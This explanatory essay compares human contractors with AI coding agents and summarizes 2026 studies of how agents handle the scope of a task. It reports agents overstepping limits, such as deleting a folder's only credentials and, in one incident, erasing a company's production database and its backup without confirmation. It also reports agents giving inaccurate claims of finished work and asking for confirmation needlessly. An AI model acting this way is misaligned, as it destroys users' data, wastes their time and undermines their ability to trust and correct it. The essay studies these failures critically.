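The rule is a poor guide when the harm is permanent, because it treats a small chance of a disaster like a larger chance of a nuisance if the average loss is the same. Suppose the developer wants to delete some old customer accounts and thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shop still needs them. If losing them would waste 200 hours, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, and under the rule she shouldn't ask. But nobody can reliably tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, and at 1 in 1,000 the expected loss is 12 minutes. Losing the accounts might also put the shop out of business, which an average in hours doesn't reflect. She should ask whatever her estimate, or first make a backup so that she can reverse the deletion.

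Embarrassment can also keep the developer from asking when she should. If she would give up 20 minutes of her time to avoid looking incompetent, she will treat a question that takes five minutes as if it took 25. She will then keep quiet about the reset links, although the owner would much rather she asked. Her fear may well be excessive, since Giurge and Bohns also cite evidence that people expect others to judge their failings more harshly than others do.

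Irrational Labs' *Deadlines just aren't real to me* describes experiments on why employees also avoid asking for more time. The researchers suspected that employees worry about how a request will make them look, partly because they underestimate how much their managers value quality compared with speed. The researchers also expected a formal policy on extensions to reduce the worry. The shop owner could apply this idea to questions by telling the developer to send him a list every day at four o'clock, so that he expects her questions and she doesn't have to justify asking them.

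A daily list also helps when the owner tires of questions. It may save him little time. In one study that Giurge and Bohns cite, employees took about 64 seconds to return to their work after dealing with new emails, so putting five questions in one message would save him only about four minutes. He is more likely to mind having to think about matters he hired her to handle. After the tenth question he may start replying "whatever you think" without reading, and then her important questions get no better answers than her trivial ones. She should save his attention for decisions where his answer could change what she does. She can make the remaining questions easier to answer by proposing an answer and explaining what depends on it.

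If the developer sends the accountant the customer list and has guessed wrong, she could expose thousands of people's details and couldn't get the file back. Doing nothing might make the tax return late. But she has three hours, so she can keep trying to reach the owner while she asks the accountant which figures the return requires. The return probably needs the shop's sales totals, not its customers' names and addresses. If so, she can send the totals, tell the owner what she has done, and leave the decision about the list to him.

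## What AI agents are told about scope and what they do

The shop owner could also give the login repair to an AI agent, which can read the site's files, change them and run commands. He would type the same sentence, "Fix the login error on our website by Friday," and give the agent the same administrator's account, which again allows much more than the request covers. AI companies publish rules for this situation, and in 2026 several groups of researchers measured how often AI agents do more than their users asked.

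### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires an AI agent to work within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI compares this to the scope-of-work document that a consulting firm draws up with a client. The agent may not act outside the scope, even if doing so would help the user. If the owner had agreed only to have the login fixed, the agent would have to leave the slow database alone, even if speeding it up would take a minute and delight him. Few human contractors work under such a strict norm against gold-plating.

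The AI agent still has plenty of freedom over method, much like a contractor with a performance work statement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects AI agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate.

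OpenAI also ranks instructions by who gives them, with its own rules first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. Text that an AI agent finds in a file or on a web page has no authority unless someone with authority has granted it. If a comment in the shop's code says "delete all accounts older than 2020", the AI agent shouldn't treat it as an order from the owner.

These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) are about other topics, such as teenagers and false premises.

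*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Hiding the shop's error message would be too literal, and redesigning the login page would be too liberal. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. The human developer did much the same when she told the owner about the weak passwords and let him decide.

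On most jobs, the two companies' rules should lead to the same behaviour, and they differ only in emphasis. OpenAI's rule works like a statement of work, in which the parties agree on limits and then keep to them. Anthropic's advice is closer to the legal test for actual authority, because Claude has to work out what a user reasonably wants from an incomplete request. Suppose the fault has also broken the password-reset page, which the owner never mentioned. An AI agent following Anthropic's advice could repair the page as part of what he meant, while one following OpenAI's rule would first have to establish whether the agreed scope includes it. However, OpenAI also wants its models to respect the intent behind an instruction.

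Both documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match its description, so we need tests to find out what AI agents actually do.

### With and without a stated limit

In a test much like the desktop example, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked AI agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful AI agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, deleted all five files when it ran the company's Sonnet 4.6 model. Three of the four products in the study destroyed the credentials.

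The researchers call an action overeager if the user didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive material such as private keys. They listed the forbidden actions for each task in advance and counted a run as overeager if it included at least one.

Each of 76 tasks had two versions of the prompt, identical except that one also stated what the user had consented to. The table shows the share of overeager runs when Claude Code used each of three models.

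| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

All three differences were statistically significant. With GLM-4.6, 13 of the 76 runs went too far without the block and none did with it. Because nothing else in the prompt changed, the block very probably caused the difference.

The result shows that these models can usually respect a limit stated in the prompt. It doesn't show that they infer limits well, because the block leaves little to infer. Qu and colleagues point out that a test that states the scope mainly measures whether an AI agent can match its actions to text. If the owner writes "don't touch the order records" and the AI agent leaves them alone, he still doesn't know what it would have done without the warning.

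Even without the block, GLM-4.6 stayed within the limits in about five runs out of six, so the result doesn't show that AI agents are unable to infer them. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers had selected the 76 tasks by hand for a pilot, and they regard the differences as an upper bound. When they later varied other features of the tasks at random, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the effect of stating the scope fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 for GLM-4.6. The pilot results also varied between rounds. Without the block, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 was 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another.

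Users also can't state limits they haven't thought of. The owner of the untidy folder could have protected the credentials with one sentence, but only if he had remembered they were there.

### Products that ask before continuing

The full benchmark has 500 tasks. Qu and colleagues kept a task only if an AI agent could complete it without doing anything forbidden, and if a scripted careful agent did fewer forbidden things than a scripted reckless one. They made about 7,500 runs, using 15 combinations of product and model. Three of the models ran in all four products.

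| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three products are more permissive. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so how often an AI agent is overeager depends heavily on the software around the model. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so there is no sign that asking first reduced task completion.

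However, the products differ in more than how often they ask, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking. The researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which may have made its results look better. The benchmark also tests AI agents with their permission checks switched off, so a user who approves each command should see fewer overeager actions than the table shows.

A person re-examined 50 runs and found that the scoring rules had flagged every overeager one, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were not overeager. All these false positives came from a single type of task.

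An agent that fails to ask before acting can do serious damage outside the laboratory. In 2026, an AI agent in the programming tool Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS during a migration, along with a backup stored in the same place. According to the first-hand account that Qu and colleagues cite, no person had to confirm the deletion.

### What users object to

Benchmark tasks are invented, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between programmers and AI agents, from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the logs for places where a user corrected the AI agent or pushed back. In a second pass, it discarded almost half of these as unsupported by the conversation, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

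Overreach appeared in 10.2% of the episodes. Some AI agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, and others were given a narrow task and added infrastructure that nobody had requested. Breaches of an explicit constraint were much more common, at 38.3%. For example, one user wanted a minimal change to allow blanks in one database column, and the AI agent expanded it into a full migration procedure.

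These percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions. They correspond to about 1,640 episodes of overreach and 6,180 breaches of constraints, or roughly 8 and 30 per hundred sessions. One session can include several episodes, and one episode can belong to several categories.

The researchers counted only failures that users objected to in the conversation, so they missed cases where a programmer quietly removed an unwanted change or never noticed it. The programmers also may not be typical, because they chose to make their logs public.

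In *Wink*, a study at Meta, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify about 42,800 runs by the company's programming agents, whether or not the user had complained. They found unrequested changes in 6.6% of runs and failures to follow instructions in 16.0%. Tang and colleagues used different definitions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but in both studies failing to follow explicit instructions was a more common problem than making unrequested changes.

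This can be true even though AI agents almost always respected a stated limit in the paired test, which used one short task and one clear block of text. In a long session, instructions accumulate over many messages and cover matters such as when the AI agent may mark a task as finished. Users also give so many instructions that even a low failure rate would produce many complaints.

Forgetting explains only part of the problem. Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of constraint breaches to AI agents not following an instruction they had clearly received, though the labels for causes were only moderately reliable. Experience at Meta also suggests that AI agents can often recover when reminded of the instruction. Nanda and colleagues built a monitor that checked for drift from the user's request and sent the AI agent a correction. The drift stopped in 1,429 of the 1,627 conversations that needed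 one correction, as judged by another language model.

In 90.5% of the failure episodes in the public logs, the user lost only time or trust. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of these involved an AI agent crossing an explicit limit, for instance by publishing a release without confirmation. But users were watching, and in 91.5% of the cases where the log recorded how the problem ended, they had to push back before the AI agent fixed it. An AI agent working overnight with nobody watching could do more harm with the same habits.

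Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell. Overreach made up a shrinking share of those problems, and breaches of constraints made up a growing share. At Meta, unrequested changes fell from 6.6% of runs with Sonnet 4.5 to 5.2% with the more capable Opus 4.5, and failures to follow instructions fell from 18.7% to 13.2%. Companies have since released newer models, so current rates may be lower still.

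### Files nobody asked for

An AI agent asked only to run one function and report the result has few reasons to change anything else. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on about 7,400 such narrow tasks, built from 115 public software projects. The agents had to complete a missing function, delete or move something, or run or test existing code. The researchers then compared each project with its original state and looked for 11 kinds of failure.

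The results varied so much that a single rate of overreach for AI agents would mean very little. On tasks that involved running or testing code, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 left unrequested files behind in 79% of runs. OpenHands did so in 78% of runs with a Qwen model but only 21% with GPT-5. When the task was to complete a function, OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the function's existing written description in 59% of runs, while Claude Code did so in 2%.

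The highest figure in the study, 98.5%, is the share of runs in which one product either didn't read files it needed or read files it didn't need. Do and colleagues mostly blame AI agents for acting before they have looked around. This is a serious fault, but it is closer to carelessness than to gold-plating.

Some of the scores are also more reliable than others. Software can check whether a file is new, but the researchers used a language model to judge four of the 11 failures. Its judgments matched people's in about 89% of cases on average, but in only 72% when the question was whether the AI agent had done what the task required.

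Do and colleagues then tried to reduce the failures in two products, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the average rate across all 11 kinds.

| Approach | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| General rules in the prompt | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Rules and narrow tools chosen for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

The general rules about being careful, such as inspecting relevant files before acting, made almost no difference on average. The narrow tools worked better because they made some mistakes harder to make. One of them could change only the body of a single function, so an AI agent using it couldn't accidentally rewrite the rest of the file. In OpenHands, the agent could still bypass the narrow tools by using the general ones, which may explain the smaller improvement there.

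The consent block had a strong effect and the rules a weak one, perhaps because the block specified what the user allowed on one particular task, while the rules gave general advice about working carefully. For the shop owner, "don't touch the order records" is probably more useful than "be careful". This explanation is only plausible, because the studies used different tasks and mostly different products.

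### When the user keeps asking

In the cases so far, the AI agent decided for itself to do more, but a user can also draw it into unnecessary work by repeating a request. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Wish Is My Commit* with refactoring, which has no natural end point. They chose 60 Java programs that were already in good condition: 50 short algorithms and ten larger pieces of student coursework. A simulated user asked Codex or Claude Code to refactor each program ten times in a row, without explaining what to change or why.

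Across five models, the AI agents left the code unchanged in response to only 454 of 3,000 requests. Most of the improvement in standard measures of quality came from the first round. Later rounds added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, with little further benefit.

On the short algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged in about the third round on average, while the three GPT models usually kept editing until about the tenth. Before they first stopped, the five models had changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained. On the larger student programs, they had changed between half and nine-tenths as many lines as the originals contained.

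An AI agent that stopped once could start again. After its first pause on the short programs, Opus 4.8 changed almost seven times the original number of lines. On the student programs, it edited the code in 72% of the rounds in which it indicated in its message that no change was needed. A keyword search identified those messages, so the exact share is uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately created a worst case, a user who can't tell good code from bad and never stops asking. The behaviour also appeared when they simulated an expert user, tried large software projects, or gave one model more time to reason. The experiment concerns the limit of obedience and doesn't measure unrequested extras, because every round of edits followed a request. The AI agents behaved like employees with a very wide zone of acceptance.

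There was no human comparison group. A freelancer paid by the hour might also have kept tidying, although she would probably have sent a bill or lost patience, and an AI agent may lack these restraints. Refusal may also be the wrong response, since someone who asks for the tenth time presumably wants something. In 275 of the 454 rounds without an edit, the AI agent asked the user for a concrete goal, much as the developer asked the owner how fast his product pages needed to be. That seems better than another rewrite or a flat refusal.

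### Asking too often and stopping too soon

An AI agent could avoid overreach completely by doing nothing, or by asking permission to open each file. If it asked that often, the owner would spend longer answering questions than explaining the job to a person. Some users complain about this lost time, which the rule for deciding when to ask also takes into account.

Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an AI agent handled a task differently than the user expected. They found 6,623 such cases and sorted them into 23 categories.

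| Complaint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent worked on something outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It stopped before the task was finished | 301 | 4.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

Complaints that an AI agent failed to ask a question outnumbered complaints that it asked a needless one by more than three to one. Needless questions may still be common, because an agent that deletes a week's work makes a better story than one that asks whether to continue. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had encountered most often were not the ones that came up most often on Reddit.

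Survey participants read short scenarios and rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. Needless asking scored 1.9 and stopping early 2.3, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. Participants also tended to rate a failure as more serious when they expected it to be hard to notice. A needless question is obvious straight away, whereas the owner might not discover for months that an AI agent had deleted some old accounts.

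These ratings support a bias towards asking before steps that are hard to undo, but not asking before every step. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, and each scenario described a single incident, so the scores don't measure how people feel about being asked many questions in a day.

An AI agent can breach an instruction by asking for confirmation too often. The constraint breaches that Tang and colleagues found include cases where agents ignored requests not to ask for confirmation, sometimes after repeated complaints. Some of the 38.3% figure therefore reflects too much caution rather than recklessness.

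AI agents also claim to have finished when they haven't. Such inaccurate reports appeared in 22.6% of the episodes in the public logs, more than twice as many as overreach did. In the tests by Do and colleagues, a product called Agno, running GPT-5, failed to do what was asked in 98% of the tasks that involved running or testing code. Claude Code failed in 0.5% of them but left unrequested files behind in 79% of runs, so a product can be very good at doing the job and poor at staying within its limits.

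### Whose limits the studies measure

In a benchmark, the researchers decide where the task ends. Some of these decisions are uncontroversial, because hardly anyone would want an AI agent to destroy the only copy of their credentials. A leftover test file is harder to judge. It may be clutter if the user only wanted to see a function's output. But programmers often include tests in their bug fixes, so an AI agent that adds one while repairing a shop's login is following common practice, even if the shop's owner never mentioned tests.

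Even the researchers who labelled bug fixes for Herbold and colleagues didn't always agree on what was part of a fix. A benchmark that sorts every change into "allowed" or "forbidden" can therefore seem more precise than it is. Its scores are most convincing for changes that nearly every user would reject.

Real complaints solve part of this problem, because the users decide what counts as too much. But users can object only to what they notice, and they may object because they have changed their minds. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 repairs for shops like this one, and 20 include a change that wasn't on the researchers' list. The owners would welcome eight of those changes and reject the other twelve, but they notice only seven of the twelve. A benchmark would give a rate of 20% and a study of complaints would give 7%, while the true rate of unwanted changes is 12%.

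Asking users whether they like the result wouldn't show whether an agent stayed within its authority either. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people often regretted delegating a task when the AI agent had exceeded its authority, even if they rated the outcome a success. Agency law likewise separates a breach of authority from its result.

A more direct test would show users every change an AI agent made and ask which they would have approved beforehand. Ideally, users would answer before learning whether the changes had worked, so that hindsight didn't influence them. None of these studies ran such a test, so the benchmarks are better evidence about which products and prompts lead to fewer forbidden actions than about how often AI agents do something their users don't want.

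## Which human practices transfer to AI agents

Whether a practice for limiting human agents also works for AI agents depends on why it works for people. A shop owner can give a developer a list of exclusions so that she knows where her job ends, and an AI agent can use the same information. The threat of not being paid restrains the developer because she wants the money, but it won't restrain an AI agent, which has no use for money.

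### Practices that work by informing the agent

A written exclusion works only if the reader understands and follows it. AI agents mostly do both on short tasks, as the paired test by Qu and colleagues showed. They breach limits more often in long sessions, but a reminder usually helps. AI agents can also speed up drafting by proposing a list of exclusions for the owner to correct.

The owner can also enforce an exclusion through software. Programs usually reach other programs through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests and often requires proof of who is making them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, consider such limits arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining a human agent. If the AI agent's account can change the login files but can't open the order records, the records are safe however the AI agent interprets the owner's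 message. But access limits can't enforce finer distinctions, such as letting the AI agent repair the login page but not redesign it.

Change requests need more software support to work for AI agents. A developer working for a fixed price has a reason to ask before she takes on more work, since she may not be paid for it otherwise. An AI agent has no such reason, so the software around it has to make it stop and wait. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the product that asks before continuing overreached least.

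But approval requests take up the owner's attention. Suppose an AI agent works overnight and leaves him 60 requests that take two minutes each to understand. He would need two hours to answer them properly, and he would probably start approving them unread. An AI agent can also fail to ask when it should. OpenAI designed Operator, an early AI agent that used a web browser, to ask before any significant or irreversible step. Desai and Riedl report that it still bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. They want researchers to study when an AI agent should clarify its authority at the start and when it should ask for confirmation just before it acts. Clarifying early often takes less of the owner's time, because one answer can cover many later steps.

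Spending caps transfer almost unchanged, since a payment card can block a charge whoever makes it. But the reason for having a cap may differ. In the server example, the developer overspent because she wanted fewer complaints. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, while AI agents often do it because they can't manage an unfamiliar task. A cap limits overspending from either cause. But an AI agent that misjudges the number of visitors may just as easily rent too little capacity, which a cap doesn't prevent. The owner also has to limit total spending across all copies of an AI agent, because ten copies with $50 each can spend $500.

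Reporting a problem without fixing it is easier still. An AI agent can mention the weak passwords without changing them, as Anthropic asks Claude to do with bugs outside the task. But the owner has to be able to trust the report. A developer who says she has finished when she hasn't may lose her next contract, whereas inaccurate reports by AI agents were common among the failures that Tang and colleagues collected, so the owner should check the agent's summary against an automatic record of which files changed.

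An AI agent needs more skill to work from a stated purpose. To see that guest checkout would serve the aim "customers must be able to buy from us on Saturday", it has to know how shops work and what this owner would refuse to risk. People find this hard too, as the US Army exercise showed. The studies of overreach don't test this skill directly, so it is too early to say whether AI agents are better or worse at it than people. Until it is tested, the owner should state his limits along with the purpose, as military commanders do.

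An agent can also learn from how the principal reacted last time. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people organise university talks by email and saves such lessons as written rules. If a speaker asks to appear by video and no rule covers this, the system stops and asks the organiser. If the organiser agrees, the system adds a rule so it can handle the next such request itself.

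Ten people tried the system in simulations over two days. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting it both write and send emails rose from about 3 to 4.3. Their comfort barely changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something, because the system would have to notice what was missing and choose the right question. The ratings don't measure whether the system's decisions were right, and all ten people already used AI daily. Still, written rules can replace part of a shared history, and the owner can read and correct them, which he can't do with a developer's memory.

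### The delegation envelope

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, April 2026) proposes the delegation envelope as a formal way to combine exclusions, caps and approvals. The envelope is the set of actions that an AI agent may take without asking because the principal has approved them in advance. Organisations already work like this when they approve a rule once instead of approving every purchase made under it.

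An action belongs to the envelope only if it meets four conditions. Leaving out the marks for time, the definition is:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of actions the AI agent could take, a is one of them, and ∧ means "and". The condition σ holds if the action fits what the request means, ε if it relies on acceptable evidence, π if it follows a permitted method, and ι if it lies within the AI agent's authority. The AI agent must ask at the edge of the envelope. Outside it, the agent must refer the decision to someone else or do nothing.

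In one example, an employee needs a new flight because a meeting has moved. The AI agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. Suppose it finds a flight for $150 more and is about to place a hold on the seat.

| Condition | What the AI agent checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ, meaning | The flight arrives before the meeting, in the same cabin | Met |
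| ε, evidence | The fare is five minutes old, and the limit is 15 minutes | Met |
| π, method | It has checked the travel policy and can release the hold | Met |
| ι, authority | The trip is domestic and costs $150 more | Met |

The AI agent may therefore place the hold. If the fare were 40 minutes old, ε would fail and the agent should look it up again. If the flight cost $260 more, ι would fail and the agent would need approval, so searching the same fares again wouldn't help. Buying the ticket is outside this envelope, so the agent needs approval even if the ticket costs $150.

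The AI agent often can't be certain that a condition is met, so Armesto and Kolb add a version in which the probability that all four are met must reach a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the action. If the AI agent is 95% sure of each condition, and the four are independent, it can be only about 81% sure of them all (0.95⁴). That might be enough to place a hold that it can release, but not to buy a nonrefundable ticket.

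Steps that are each permitted can also add up to something forbidden. A company may let an employee draft some payments and approve others, but not approve a payment she drafted. An envelope therefore needs rules about sequences of actions as well as single actions, much as the shop's allowance for small changes needs a cap on their total.

Armesto and Kolb offer a framework and hypotheses but no experiment, and both are executives at a company that develops products in this area. The formula also leaves the hardest part, deciding whether an action "fits what the request means", to σ. The developer had to make the same decision when she read the owner's message about the login. The envelope is most useful for showing which condition has failed, because that determines whether the AI agent should search, ask or stop.

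An envelope also takes work to write. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring the seconds of human time that each authorised action requires, and they warn that too many rules can shift the labour to reviewers. If the shop owner needs two hours to define an envelope, it makes little sense for one login repair, but over 60 repairs it takes him only two minutes each.

### When extra work costs almost nothing

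A developer who likes adding features eventually gets tired, runs out of time or takes on another client, which limits how many extras she adds even if nobody stops her. An AI agent doesn't get tired or give up free time to do extra work. When Jiang and colleagues kept asking AI agents to tidy programs that were already in good condition, the agents usually kept editing.

The owner's share of the work doesn't shrink as quickly. Most of the work created by the surprise Google sign-in was upkeep. An AI agent might build the feature in ten minutes, but the shop would still have to maintain it. An AI agent might make the upkeep easier too, but somebody would still have to decide whether the shop should offer the feature. If the agent added ten small extras in ten minutes and the owner needed fifteen minutes to understand each one, he would spend two and a half hours on work he never ordered.

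Kolt expects capable AI agents to be expensive to monitor because they can work at superhuman speed and scale. He thinks using other AI agents as monitors is promising but risky, since they can have the same faults. For the shop, an AI reviewer could perhaps cut the ten extras to the two that matter, but the owner would then depend on its judgement of what matters to him.

Payment rules can make unrequested work a bigger problem when an AI agent does it. A contractor usually can't make a client pay for work that nobody ordered. But many AI services charge for the computing they use, so the owner may pay for an agent's extras before seeing them.

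A person's extra effort is also a sign of goodwill. If the developer stays late to help a packer, she gives up free time she values, and the owner can reasonably infer that she cares about the shop. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is informative because someone who didn't care would be less willing to make the sacrifice. An AI agent makes no such sacrifice when it does extra work, so the owner can infer very little from that work about how the agent will behave when he isn't looking.

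The rule "propose, do not add" therefore matters more for AI agents than for people, even though the usual restraint behind it is missing. This is why OpenAI's strict rule against acting outside the agreed scope makes sense. But because extra work takes an AI agent little effort, it can build the Google sign-in on a separate copy of the site, let the owner try it, and delete the copy if he isn't interested. A human developer would want an hour's pay for a much rougher mock-up. The owner should still limit the number of proposals, because an AI agent could easily produce a hundred.

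### Liability without an agent to sue

If the developer signs a hosting contract without authority, the owner can claim his losses from her. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), an article by the law firm Venable, describes liability in such cases as often shared between principal and agent or shifted from one to the other. The risk of liability gives a human agent a reason to stay within her authority. An AI agent that signed the same contract would have no savings to lose, and the owner would have nobody to sue except perhaps the company that made it.

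Agency law is an imperfect fit for software because, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control, whereas software doesn't agree to anything. The legal test for actual authority can still be useful as an instruction. Even if no court would treat an AI agent as the owner's legal agent, it can consider what a reasonable reader would conclude from the owner's words and conduct about what it is allowed to do.

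Lawyers mostly attribute an AI agent's acts to the people and companies behind it. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents*, AI agents aren't legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat an AI agent as its deployer's instrument and to hold the deployer to what the agent does. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reads a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

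Air Canada tried to avoid this result after its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable anyway. Desai and Riedl worry that the more the law treats software as an independent agent, the more companies will try to escape responsibility this way.

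The maker of the software may be liable too. In July 2024, a California district court let a discrimination case go ahead against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the software had acted as the employers' agent.

Liability can therefore still deter people, though not the AI agent, and how well it does so depends on what those people can control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that liability deters nothing when it makes a human principal pay for harm he had no practicable way to prevent. It proposes that people deploy AI agents through limited-liability companies called "A-corps". Yet even an owner who can't foresee that an AI agent will delete his database can usually decide whether to give it access and whether to keep a backup elsewhere. Liability gives him a reason to take those decisions seriously.

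Programmers could try to make AI agents fear losses of their own. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI system that cared about its own resources would have conflicts of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Giving agents this fear would therefore create the problem that agency law tries to solve.

Conflicts of interest can arise even without that step. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because the agent's maker has a deal with the more expensive shop. The agent stays within the user's limit but still cheats him. A human agent who did this would breach her duty of loyalty, and her principal could seek a remedy from her. With an AI agent, the user has to seek a remedy from the maker, and he may never learn about the deal.

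### Reputation and repeated dealing

People also behave well because they want to be hired again. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) studied how far firms rely on this by interviewing 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. He found that firms often planned their deals loosely and seldom used the law to settle disputes. One packaging manufacturer checked its orders for five days in each of four years. In 59.5% to 75% of them, there was no agreement on terms and conditions or no binding contract at all.

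Such deals worked because the people who wrote and read the specifications knew the customs of their industries, which filled many of the gaps. Both sides also had something to lose. A dissatisfied buyer could withhold payment, order elsewhere next time or complain to other buyers. Some buyers sent suppliers' managers report cards with grades. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about cancellations expected that they could cancel an order if they paid the seller's major expenses, although this would legally be a breach of contract. Sellers accepted cancellations because they wanted the next order.

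A standard condition from economics, which Macaulay doesn't use, shows when future business is enough to keep someone honest. Suppose the developer can gain G once by overstepping her mandate, for instance by charging for work the owner didn't order. He finds out and never hires her again. Continuing to work for him would have been worth v to her in every future period, and she values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain today. She loses:

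δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = [δ/(1 − δ)] × v

Overstepping therefore doesn't pay if G ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × v.

If the one-off gain is 100 and the future value is 20 per period, the result depends on how much she cares about the future.

| δ | Value of the future work she would lose | Does overstepping for 100 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 × 20 = 180 | No |
| 0.8 | 4 × 20 = 80 | Yes |

The threshold is δ = 5/6, or about 0.83. The same calculation explains why the extra wage in Raith's theory of employment keeps an employee obedient.

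The value of δ also depends on how likely the relationship is to last. If she discounts each period by only 5%, but there is a 15% chance that the shop closes before the next one, δ falls to about 0.81 and overstepping benefits her. It can also benefit her if the owner might not find out. At δ = 0.9, a 50% chance of discovery cuts the expected loss from 180 to 90, which is less than the gain of 100.

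Macaulay's interviews fit this reasoning. Perhaps the most common contract case that firms took to the appeal courts was a dealer suing a manufacturer for ending his franchise, when there was no longer any future business to protect. Macaulay called his study preliminary and acknowledged that his sample could easily be biased, so it is better evidence of how such relationships work than of how common they are.

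An AI agent doesn't earn v, so it loses no income if the shop takes its business elsewhere. The company that sells the agent does have future sales to protect, but it can respond to a fault only by changing the agent's training or software. It will do that sooner for a fault that thousands of customers notice than for one shop's ruined login page.

Buyers can also use reputation to predict what they will get, and here AI agents may have an advantage over people. A reference from the developer's last client covers one job, while copies of the same AI agent may have worked for thousands of shops. The owner can learn a lot from those shops' experience if he checks that it concerns the same version and the same product. A model's name alone is a poor reference, because Qu and colleagues found that the same model could behave very differently from one product to another.

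### Wages, training and resentment

Better pay can widen the developer's zone of acceptance because it makes up for tasks she dislikes. An AI agent needs no such payment because, as far as anyone knows, packing lists are no more tedious to it than programming. By Simon's reasoning, its zone should be very wide. But the owner can't pay the agent to accept orders outside that zone, because the agent's maker set those limits in training.

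*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) measured how training changes the range of advice a model will give. Park wrote 20 business decisions, each with a cautious or principled option and one that favoured profit or efficiency. In one, contamination in a food factory is still below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing or stop to find the cause. The open model Llama 3.1 8B favoured the principled option in 10 of the 20 decisions before its maker trained it to follow instructions and values, and in 19 afterwards.

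Park then added pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy or shareholder demands, and counted how often it reversed a model's preference for the principled option.

| Model | Cases tested | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 30 | 66.7% |
| Llama after this training | 57 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 1.7% |

The comparison between the two Llama versions is the most informative because they differ only in this later training. It supports the view that a model's maker decides much of what the model will recommend, and that a customer can't easily change this with a few sentences of context. But the models were small, and Park asked them only for advice, not to carry out orders. Whether such firmness is a problem depends on the case. The owner might be annoyed if an AI agent refused to make a legitimate cost cut, but his customers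 would be glad if it refused to ignore contamination.

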